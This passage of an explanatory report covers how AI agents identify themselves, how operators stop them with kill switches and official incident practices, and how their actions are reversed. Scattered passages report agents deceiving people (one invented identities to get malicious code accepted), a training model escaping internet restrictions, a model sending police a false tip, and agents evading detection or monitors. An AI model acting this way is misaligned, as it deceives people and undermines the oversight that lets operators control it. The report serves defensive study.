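4. **Decision and log:** the airline records the directory's address next to the request and decides what to do. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that customers of its checking service can still challenge, delay or block an agent whose signature is valid.
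5. **Withdrawal:** if someone steals the private key, the travel company removes the public key from its directory and publishes a new one.

Withdrawing a stolen key can be slow. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key, so the travel company can't warn the airline directly. The airline will accept the stolen key until its stored copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in one of the draft's examples. If the airline notices the theft first, it can block the directory's address, but that also blocks any of the travel company's legitimate agents that share the address.

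The log may also fail to prove what the agent requested. A minimal signature covers the airline's domain but not the page or the content of the request, and anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on the same site until it expires. If the agent appears to have bought 40 tickets, a minimal signature shows that the key's holder signed a request to the airline, but not that the request was for 40 tickets. To prove that, the agent would also have to sign the page's address and a digest, a short code calculated from the content. Meunier and Major leave this optional, partly because most automated requests only read pages. A website that takes orders would be wise to require it.

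Even a fully signed request doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised its actions. The airline can recognise the travel company's service next time, but it doesn't learn which customer wanted the fare or how much they agreed to spend.

### A purchase with limits attached

When an agent pays with its user's card number, the shop can't tell what the user allowed the agent to buy. One solution is for the user to sign a statement of the limits that the agent can show the shop. For example, an office manager could sign a statement allowing an agent to buy a printer by Friday for at most $300.

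1. The manager's payment app shows her the terms: one printer, up to $300, before Saturday. She approves them on her phone, and the app signs them together with the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use the authorisation.
2. The agent finds a printer for $260. It sends the order and the authorisation to the shop and signs them with its own key.
3. The shop checks both signatures and compares the order with the terms. It then signs the final bill.
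4. The payment provider compares the bill with the terms, checks that nobody has used or cancelled the authorisation, and pays the shop.
5. The shop and the payment provider keep the signed documents. In a dispute, they can compare what the manager allowed, what the agent ordered and what the shop charged.

The payment provider's check is essential because the agent could show the same authorisation to two shops, and each would find it valid. Only someone who sees both bills can tell that the manager is about to buy two printers. The manager would also cancel through the provider, since she doesn't know which shops the agent will visit.

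Signed limits would have prevented some of the mistaken payments discussed earlier. An agent with authority only to settle existing invoices couldn't have bought itself $40,000 of computing credit. If the manager had authorised a payment to a particular account, rather than to "Harlow", the agent couldn't have paid the wrong supplier. A thief with an employee's password could still sign a new authorisation, unless signing also required the employee's phone. The limits also don't ensure that the agent chooses well, so it could still spend $299 on a poor printer.

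Several payment schemes launched in 2025 use parts of this design. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instructions and the final basket in signed documents called mandates. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests to help shops recognise approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent.

### Extending OAuth

The OAuth standard lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. If you allow a scheduling app to read your calendar, the calendar service gives the app a token that works for that purpose and usually expires. An agent can use such a token too, but Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that the token works only at the service that issued it, so it can't connect an agent's actions at a bank with its actions on a forum, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.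 An ordinary token also may not show whether the user or an agent chose an action.

Token exchange, a 2020 OAuth extension, lets a token identify both the user and whoever is acting for them. More recent drafts adapt this idea to AI agents. Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group in February to consider a related proposal for distributing the keys behind signed web requests. Its options range from pseudonymous keys to tokens that record a delegation. Meunier and Major's draft leaves delegation to other specifications.

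NIST is working on the same problem inside organisations. In February 2026 it proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity and authorisation standards, including OAuth, to their agents.

The designs establish different facts:

| Design | An agent acted | Which agent | For whom | With what permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the sender is honest | Product name, unverified | No | No |
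| Signed web request | Yes, if the agent signs | Usually the service, not the instance | No | No |
| Ordinary OAuth token | Not always | The app | The account holder | Yes, at one service |
| Signed purchase authorisation | Yes | Yes, by its key | The payer | Yes, for one purchase |
| Instance ID | Yes | Yes | Only with identity binding | Only if the ID includes it |

### How many agents identify themselves

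Few agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. They found no documentation that 21 of these agents disclosed by default that they were AI. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and ranges of internet addresses, which websites can use to recognise them. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

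These figures describe what developers documented. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' behaviour, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. The index also includes 13 tools for automating work within businesses, which may have less need to identify themselves to outside websites. But it covers well-known products, mostly from large companies, and home-made agents could easily do worse.

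Adoption has probably increased since then. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that bot-detection companies have begun to support signed requests, which should give developers more reason to sign. It also explains that many web-browsing agents are hard to recognise because they use ordinary Chromium-based browsers, so their user-agent strings look like those of a person using the same browser.

Traffic studies show a lot of automation but can't show how much of it goes unidentified. Cloudflare found that automated systems of all kinds, not only AI agents, made 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites data from the security company Human Security showing that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025 and that 77% of the traffic from agents went to product search pages. Cloudflare and Human Security both sell services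 for dealing with bots.

The counts also miss many of the agents that matter most here. Fortune (2026) explains that detection systems can count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, so agents that browse like people often evade them. A higher count could mean that there are more agents or that more of them have started to identify themselves.

Researchers are therefore trying to identify agents without their cooperation. One method is fingerprinting, which combines clues such as details of the network connection and the way a visitor uses a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares agents with 30 human participants and three web crawlers, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sends agents to decoy websites to collect their fingerprints. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) plants unique pieces of text on 20 websites.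 If a chatbot later repeats one of them, the researchers can tell which visitor collected it and compare the name that visitor gave with the names the chatbot's developer has declared.

A fingerprint can suggest which agent product visited a website, but it won't show whom the agent was working for or what they allowed it to do. A software update may change the fingerprint, and an operator who knows which clues a website uses can try to make the agent look like a human visitor.

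### How harmful agents can avoid identification

Signing is voluntary, so the easiest way for an operator to avoid identification is not to sign. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its web address and publish a new key at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

A criminal can also steal an identifier, and then an innocent operator may get the blame. The more people trust identifiers, the harder it will be for that operator to prove that someone else sent the request. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

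An agent may also act through a person's account. An agent working in its user's browser may already be logged in to the user's bank. The bank knows which customer is responsible but doesn't know that an agent is making the payment, so it can't apply any lower limit it has set for agents. People can also lend an agent their ID, or use the ID to buy something and pass it on to the agent, much as adults buy alcohol for teenagers.

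An agent can get around limits on individual agents by splitting a task among sub-agents. If a bank lets any agent transfer $1,000 a day, 50 sub-agents can transfer $50,000 a day unless the bank can tell that they came from the same agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest linking each sub-agent's ID to its parent's. In their example, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The phone company logs the sub-agents' IDs, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

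They concede that the police might also catch the scammer by tracing internet addresses, though more slowly. The scammer could avoid IDs by running the agents himself or choosing AI companies that don't issue them. Even a cooperative company can lose track, because a user can copy the instructions from one session into a new one by hand.

Identifiers are more useful against faulty delegation than against theft, because a thief will make sure that his agent doesn't carry one. A company whose ordering agent has started to flood a supplier with orders has no reason to disguise the agent, and will usually want the supplier to tell it about the problem.

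An agent with a self-originated goal is harder to identify because it might try to avoid identification, as the Mythos 5 agent did when it invented several people to get malicious code accepted. An operator willing to identify the agent can keep the private key on a separate machine that signs everything leaving the network. The agent then can't send an unsigned request unless it finds another way out.

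### Refusing agents and tracing them

A website can refuse agents that don't identify themselves, which can prevent harm, or it can admit them and try to trace any that cause harm. Tracing an agent establishes thin identity, meaning the link to a person that a court needs to award damages. It also lets the victim find out whom to ask to shut the agent down.

Investigators can sometimes trace agents without an identifier, as when Hugging Face found out whose agents had attacked it. Identifiers could make such investigations faster, but only if somebody kept the logs.

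Websites that want to refuse unidentified agents have difficulty recognising them. Meunier and Major point out that a request without a signature could come from an agent or a person. Refusing every unsigned request would turn away nearly all human visitors, so websites have to guess which requests come from agents.

A hypothetical shop gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents that don't identify themselves. Its detector catches 95% of these agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents. The shop therefore blocks 19,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of the visitors it turns away are human. Many of the blocked agents were probably there to buy something for a customer.

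An online shop doesn't have to guess which visitors are agents if it gives agents a separate interface, which Chan, Wei and colleagues call an agent channel. The shop could require every agent there to show an ID. If harmful instructions started to spread from agent to agent, the shop could close the interface while people went on shopping. Fortune reports that companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have launched command-line tools for agents, although these don't necessarily require an ID.

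Agents will use such a channel if it is faster and more reliable than the website built for people. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last, because agents are getting better at using ordinary websites. Operators who want to avoid identification would also be the last to switch.

Some transactions justify asking everyone for identification. Banks already check who their customers are, and few people would object to an extra check before a $50,000 transfer, though the same check would be absurd for reading the news. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most useful when agents make large payments or contact people. They want services to remain open to agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how often these agents can use them.

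### Privacy and small developers

Identity binding requires someone to collect information about the people behind agents, and others could steal or misuse it. Chan, Wei and colleagues worry that the loss of anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. For example, a whistleblower who uses an agent to send documents to a journalist may have good reason not to attach an ID.

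An ID could reveal a lot about an agent's owner even if it doesn't include their name. If a personal agent used the same ID for years, websites could combine their records to learn about the owner's interests, as they do with cookies. Advertisers could then try to influence what the agent recommends, and a government could force the agent's provider to reveal the owner. Criminals could use leaked records to find out which agents handle large sums and which websites those agents visit, then plant hidden instructions on those sites.

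A trusted intermediary could reduce these risks by holding the owner's identity and releasing it only when there is a good legal reason. Internet providers already do something similar in criminal investigations. Meunier and Major also advise tying a signing key to a company or a role, such as collecting news, rather than to an individual.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit how much of it they accept, without tying a request to a specific sender. A website could refuse abusive agents without knowing whose they were. This works well for an agent that looks up train times but badly for one that moves money, because the victim of a theft would have nobody to pursue.

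The burden on small developers depends on what websites require. Signing is fairly cheap, since a developer needs only a pair of keys and a web address. Meunier and Major contrast this with buying a dedicated block of internet addresses, which is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. But websites can still refuse an agent with a valid signature, and a new developer has no reputation to rely on.

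Companies that protect many websites may end up making much of this decision. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* describes how the company began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new customers' websites. That policy doesn't apply to every agent, but it shows how much influence a default setting can have. Cloudflare also runs a programme for verified bots and sells tools for controlling other bots, so it has a commercial interest in agents having to identify themselves.

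People who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue an ID. If websites start to require IDs, these people could lose access or have to use a large company's agent instead. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issuing of security certificates so that small websites could get them easily. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026), another draft, would let developers publish a description of an agent's purpose and expected request rate. A website could use this to decide whether to admit an unfamiliar agent, then check whether the agent kept to the stated rate.

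## Shutdown tools and official practice for stopping an agent

Finding an agent's operator helps a victim only if the operator can then stop the agent. Containment, which means cutting off an agent's ability to keep acting or spreading, is much easier while the operator still controls the agent's accounts and computers than when nobody does. But stopping one part of an agent may leave its other parts running.

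### What an operator can cut off

Suppose a furniture shop asks an agent to reduce the prices of its discontinued chairs, and the agent starts reducing the price of everything. The agent runs on the shop's server. It uses a model hosted by an AI company to choose its next step, and it logs in to the online catalogue with an access token. It has written a program that changes the prices one after another, and it has started two sub-agents on a cloud service to email customers about the sale.

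| What the shop cuts off | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs to the agent | The agent's choice of new steps | The price-changing program, which doesn't need the model |
| The catalogue token | The price changes | The emails, and any work that uses other accounts |
| The server's network access | The price changes and the agent's contact with the model | The sub-agents in the cloud |
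| The server itself | The agent and its program | The sub-agents, and any other program that has a copy of the token |
| The sub-agents | The emails | The agent, which can start new sub-agents |

If the shop has time for only one step, it should revoke the token, because every wrong price passes through the catalogue. This may not work immediately, since some systems accept a revoked token until it expires. The shop also has to restore the old prices.

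Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating a single computer may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. The workshop report says more work is needed on revoking credentials and on containing agents based on their permissions rather than the machine they run on.

Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. If a payroll agent is shut down halfway through the month's payments, half the staff don't get paid, and someone has to work out who they are.

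### The tools announced in November 2026

OpenAI built its new shutdown system, Control Room, after it had trouble stopping one of its models. In September 2026, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the expected automatic shutdown didn't happen. Staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

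Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, works by refusing to let a model produce anything more. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the process:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an ID for it from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
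3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room records it as terminated and the engine refuses all its later requests.

The system stores approvals for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, so a job can keep running after the order to stop. OpenAI says the delay is at most 35 seconds and that the company is trying to reduce it to zero.

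OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write many different programs for their jobs and often change them. A shutdown instruction inside each program would be easy to break, and an agent might be able to tamper with it. If Control Room itself fails, the engine refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system, since they would bypass the check.

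Control Room cuts off only the first item in the furniture shop's table. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of a research job may keep running without the model. The system stops every model that shares the job's ID, which should include sub-agents started under that ID. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. OpenAI says it already has ways to take down a model in its public products, but doing so affects all the model's users.

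A company that runs agents made by someone else needs its own way to shut them down. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched a tool for this on 3 November. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from half a dozen competitors, so CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was exaggerating when he said that people building agents "never had the off button" (The Indian Express, *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*). One of the competing products can cut off an agent's access to particular tools and data. Another can act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low.

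An authorised administrator can use CrowdStrike's switch to stop an agent, prevent it from starting again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut its access to the company's network. The switch works first at the gateway, a checkpoint for the agent's traffic, although the announcement promises to end an agent "where it runs". CrowdStrike says the switch will work "soon" on the computer itself. Until then, a program that the agent has already started on that computer might keep running. The ban on restarting also doesn't cover a copy of the agent on a computer outside the chosen group.

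Microsoft's approach is to limit in advance what an agent can do. In June 2026 it introduced Execution Containers, a kit that lets developers restrict what an agent can access. Microsoft (2026) argues that agents need such limits more than ordinary applications do, because they often generate their code as they run, so nobody can review it beforehand. The strictest version of this approach gives an agent permissions for one task and withdraws them when the task ends. If the furniture shop's agent had been able to change only the prices of discontinued chairs, its mistake would have cost much less, however long it took anyone to notice.

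All these descriptions come from the companies that make the tools. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results for Control Room or how often the tool has stopped a job by mistake.

### How much an agent does before it stops

The speed of the switch is usually the least important part of the delay:

actions taken = actions per second × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

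A hypothetical agent takes two actions a second. Its operator notices a problem after ten minutes and immediately orders it to stop, but the agent takes another 35 seconds to do so. By then it has taken 2 × (600 + 35) = 1,270 actions, 1,200 of them before the operator noticed the problem.

| Change to the example | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| None | 1,270 |
| The agent stops instantly | 1,200 |
| The operator notices after 5 minutes | 670 |
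| The operator notices after 30 minutes | 3,670 |
| The operator takes 2.5 hours to decide | 19,270 |
| The agent can take only one action every 10 seconds | About 64 |

An instant stop would prevent only 70 actions, while noticing the problem five minutes sooner would prevent 600. As Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

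According to TechSpot, OpenAI said in August that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, which is much longer than 35 seconds. Some harm goes unnoticed for far longer. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Parnes in TechRadar, and by then no shutdown tool would have made any difference to that tip.

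OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A small company might not want to raise its computing bill by a fifth, but it could monitor only the agents that can move money or delete files.

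Most of the delay in September came after the alert, while people worked out whether the run should have stopped. A monitor that can order a shutdown itself removes this delay, and The Insider reports that OpenAI's monitor can now order one. But such a monitor will also stop some harmless jobs. These mistakes matter less in a laboratory, where a researcher can restart a training run, than in a shop that is serving customers.

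The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to the damage it does. An agent that deletes a database does most of its harm in the first second, while one that reads 1,270 web pages may do none. A speed limit on every action would be a nuisance, but an operator could apply it only to payments and deletions. The limit would also have to cover the agent's sub-agents.

### The ten practices

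In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to. These practices contain the most detailed official advice on stopping agents.

The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term in official communications and in documents not required by statute, as ExecutiveGov explains. It applies especially to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The National Law Review sets out the practices in five stages:

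- **Prepare (practices 1 and 2):** give an agent only the access its task requires, and let it contact only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to find weaknesses frequently. They should build ways to stop agents quickly, practise using them, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect (practices 3 and 4):** define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. Keep the logs where the agent can't change them. Plant "canaries", which are decoys that reveal an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Test the monitors by attacking them.
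- **Respond (practices 5 and 6):** stop the affected run automatically and pause similar agents. Revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild the systems it compromised and remove its hidden ways back in. Preserve the evidence, including actions that the safeguards blocked.
- **Recover (practice 7):** before restarting, check that the monitors and shutdown tools work. Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and record what risk remains.
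- **Report (practices 8 to 10):** tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target. Make any reports the law requires, offer further details to NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

Several of these are meant to reduce the time it takes to decide whether to stop an agent. The agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or show signs of tampering. Such a policy might have prevented the confusion at OpenAI in September, because the reviewer would have known what had to be done once an alert was acknowledged.

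The agencies pay particular attention to agents that copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. Either action could put the agent beyond the reach of a tool like Control Room.

Pausing similar agents makes sense because agents built on the same model may find the same shortcut. But an operator with poor records won't know which agents are similar or what they have accessed or changed. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that doesn't understand how far an incident has spread could suspend far more than it needs to. It therefore proposes judging AI systems on how well their operators can both observe and contain them.

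Wiping the server stops an agent quickly but may destroy the only evidence of what it did. It would usually be better to first cut off the agent's access to the model and the network, then copy the server's contents before rebuilding it. Such records can contain customers' private information. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's workshop also raised this problem.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies advise against any recovery method that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time. For example, rewarding a model for not setting off the monitor might teach it to hide its rule-breaking instead of stopping.

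The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. If they do, a company that never tested its shutdown tool could have to explain why in a negligence case.

### What the guidance offers victims

Parnes, a Mitiga executive, complained that the practices address laboratories rather than the organisations their agents harm. He also notes in TechRadar that the guidance lists four layers for operators to monitor but leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. Its instruction to revoke credentials covers only those the laboratories control. If an agent has obtained a token for a victim's database, killing the agent leaves the token valid, and only the victim can cancel it.

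The criticism is fair, though the reporting practices do give victims some help. Under them, laboratories should share timelines and transcripts with the victim's investigators, who could otherwise spend weeks working out what happened. And much of the rest would be useless to victims, because they can't pause someone else's agent or rebuild its training environment.

Parnes suggests that potential victims can instead give every agent on their systems its own short-lived credential, so that cancelling it doesn't lock out people or other agents. After an incident, they should look for anything the agent left behind, such as new app permissions or notes for other agents. Parnes also suggests that contracts with AI suppliers say how quickly the supplier must report an incident.

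### Planned guidance and proposed laws

NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, but hasn't decided whether to add a separate part on misuse and malfunctions. That part would probably help a business whose AI purchasing agent makes a mistake more than the update would. NIST is also considering changes to its guides on logs and information sharing. It plans more exercises and has said later work may cover agentic AI further.

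MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines, although workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. The last revision of SP 800-61 came in 2025, 13 years after the previous one (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). Another gap that long would make the guide nearly useless for incidents involving agents.

Lawmakers have started to consider compulsory shutdown tools. A bill called the Kill Switch Act was before the US Congress in August 2026, according to Forkast. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order setting up an expert panel on AI safety. The Indian Express reports that the panel will study whether advanced AI systems should have a kill switch and how one might work.

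Two other federal proposals address the aftermath of an incident. A Senate bill described by The Vanguard USA would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September, would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov. The board could not regulate, but it could establish how long an agent ran before anyone noticed and how long people then took to stop it.

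## Reversing automated actions: designs, tests and real restorations

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The furniture shop that revoked its agent's catalogue token still had wrong prices to correct and customers who had bought furniture at those prices. The shop can correct its catalogue whenever it likes, but it can't reverse a sale without dealing with the customer.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a test of how agents recover from failures, sort actions into three classes:

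- **Reversible:** someone can restore exactly what was there before, as with a changed price. Restoring a system to its earlier state is called rollback.
- **Compensatable:** nobody can take the action back, but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. The new action is a compensating action.
- **Irreversible:** nothing restores the earlier state or makes up for its loss, as when an agent publishes a secret.

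Whether an action can be reversed depends on the system around it. Deleting an email is final if nobody has a copy. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *GoEX* that the software running an agent save a copy before each deletion, so that the deletion can be reversed. Reversibility can also change with time, since some email services let people recall a message only for a short while after sending it.

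### Four ways to reverse an action

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. If the furniture shop restores last night's copy of its catalogue, every price will be right again, even if nobody knows which ones the agent changed. But the shop will lose the listings for the three sofas that its staff added this morning.

An action log lists what the agent did. If the log includes each old price, the shop can reverse the agent's changes and keep the sofas. If the software logs an action only after the agent takes it, a crash in between could leave the action with no record. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each action as "pending" before the agent takes it and marks it as completed afterwards.

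For the customers, the shop could take compensating actions, such as cancelling their orders, refunding them and perhaps adding a voucher. RAC automates this by pairing an agent's tools with compensating actions, which it runs when a task fails. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that looks up the weather, but dangerous for one that sends email, which may have no compensating action because its effects can't be undone.

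A staged commit keeps an agent's work provisional until the task is complete. The agent writes its new prices in a draft catalogue, and the manager publishes or discards the draft. This is a defence, because the wrong prices never reach a customer, whereas the other three methods are usually remedies.

### A trip with four steps

Suppose a company's agent books a trip for an engineer. It reserves a hotel room, charges $600 to the company's card, deletes the engineer's old travel record, and emails the hotel a confidential file with a scan of her passport. Then someone notices that the agent booked the wrong week.

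| Step | How to reverse it | Cost of reversal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the room | Cancel the reservation | $50 fee | The hotel has turned away another guest |
| Charge the card | Ask for a refund | $10 in exchange losses and a week's wait | Nothing important |
| Delete the old record | Restore it from a snapshot | A few minutes of work, plus storage for the snapshot | Nothing, if the snapshot is complete |
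| Email the file | Ask the hotel to delete it | Little money, but no guarantee | Copies in inboxes and backups |

The company can reverse the first three steps for $60 and some inconvenience, but not the email, because even a helpful hotel may not know everywhere its systems have stored the passport scan.

The email should therefore come last. Suppose each of the other steps has a 5% chance of failing, and any failure cancels the trip. The chance that at least one fails is:

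1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If the agent sends the email first, then in about 140 of every 1,000 trips the hotel will receive the passport of a guest who isn't coming. Sending the email only after the other steps have succeeded prevents this.

Waiting doesn't help if the agent has the wrong week or the wrong email address, so a person should also approve the email. The booking exists by then, so the approver can check its dates and compare the address with the hotel's. The approver also answers only one question per trip, and so is less likely to click "yes" without reading.

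An approval to send someone a file should cover only that file and that recipient. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, who clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation. The agent then ran a command that deleted files across the user's home folders.

An agent arranging a trip may have to take two irreversible steps, such as emailing a passport scan and paying a non-refundable deposit. Only one can come last, so the first may succeed and the second fail. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) explains that software between an agent and outside services can't prevent this unless the services offer a way to commit both steps together. Otherwise, the software can only retry, stop, and record which step went through.

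### From undo buttons to staged commits

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed GoEX, an early design for reversing agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the code behind it beforehand. Letting an agent act first is reasonable only if its user can undo the action or limit the damage, so GoEX provides for both.

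GoEX can undo actions in two ways. It can have a language model write a reverse command for each action, or it can save the earlier version of a file or hold a database change open until the user confirms it. Saved versions are more reliable but take more storage and computing. A reverse command can easily be wrong. For example, if an agent sent one Slack message, a command that deletes the last five messages would also remove four that the agent didn't send. GoEX can test a reverse command on a small imitation of the database before anyone relies on it.

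GoEX limits which accounts an agent can use for irreversible actions. For example, an agent asked to send a Slack message can access Slack but not the user's bank. Patil and colleagues describe how GoEX works but report no recovery rates.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured recovery. Their system, Atomix, lets an agent make reservations immediately but holds back its emails until the whole task is ready to commit. If a step fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the emails.

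Atomix was tested on 30 simulated customer service tasks for an online shop, with 30% of the agent's tool calls deliberately made to fail. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Most of the alternatives achieved 0–7%, but restoring a saved checkpoint and retrying achieved 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix. The failure rate was far higher than a normal business would expect, so these percentages are useful only for comparing methods.

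A second test showed the weakness of checkpoints. The agent prepared an email as part of a task that then failed, so the email should never have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails put in the wrong class | 300 |

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but doesn't retrieve an email from someone's inbox. Two of the other methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool than Atomix, which needed about 17 lines and added only microseconds to each action. Those lines matter, as the bottom row of the table shows, because Atomix holds back an email only if a developer has correctly marked emails as irreversible.

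*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to everything an agent does in a task. The agent edits a temporary copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole, which can reveal problems that no single step would. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the key.

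Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks with a hidden risk of this kind. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Methods based on existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed both the tasks and the rules that Cordon checked, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

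They also tested rollback on five failed tasks, three times each. Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to undo the failed step, and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, a version-control tool, never allowed the agent to continue, because Git ignored files it wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 trials but did not restore changed file permissions.

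Human approval took much longer than rollback. When someone approved every risky task, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. The delay is small if the approver is already at the screen, but a busy manager might not reply for hours.

Rollback can also save work. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) made tools fail late in a task and had the agent repeat only the interrupted turn. The agent completed 27 to 29 of 30 goals, depending on the version of the method. One version used about 20% less energy per completed goal than restarting the whole task.

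### When nobody knows whether the action happened

An agent renews a $1,200 subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees an error and pays again. The agent's log shows that it sent the first payment, but not whether the payment company received it.

Sah and colleagues tested agents on 12 business tasks in which such a confirmation went missing. When the confirmation arrived normally, the agents completed the task in 84% of attempts. When the researchers repeated those successful attempts without the confirmation, the agents recovered in only 47%. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate payment, message or other action in 53% of trials.

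A common solution is to attach a unique number to each request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. On the three tasks where the service supported this, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. But most services didn't support it, so duplicates still occurred in 45% of trials overall. The agent's operator can't fix this alone. In the trip example, the company can number its request to the hotel, but only the hotel or its payment provider can refuse to charge the card twice.

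The main test used two small language models, which are far weaker than the best current ones, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with newer commercial models. No model can confirm that a payment has gone through if it has no way to check. A good agent would look for the payment in the subscription account before trying again.

### Recovery in everyday use

Public reports suggest that recovery tools often fail to restore users' work fully. Hapuarachchi searched for accounts of people using such tools in real work with 38 systems that run AI agents, mostly coding agents. Of the 128 accounts he found, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure, and ten were unclear. Rollback fully restored the work in only one of 15 accounts.

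One user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its "revert" command reversed the main agent's changes but not those of its sub-agents. Both tools worked as designed but didn't do what these users needed.

The figures are not failure rates, because most of the accounts come from pages where people report software problems and rarely mention that an undo worked. AI models did most of the classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every result.

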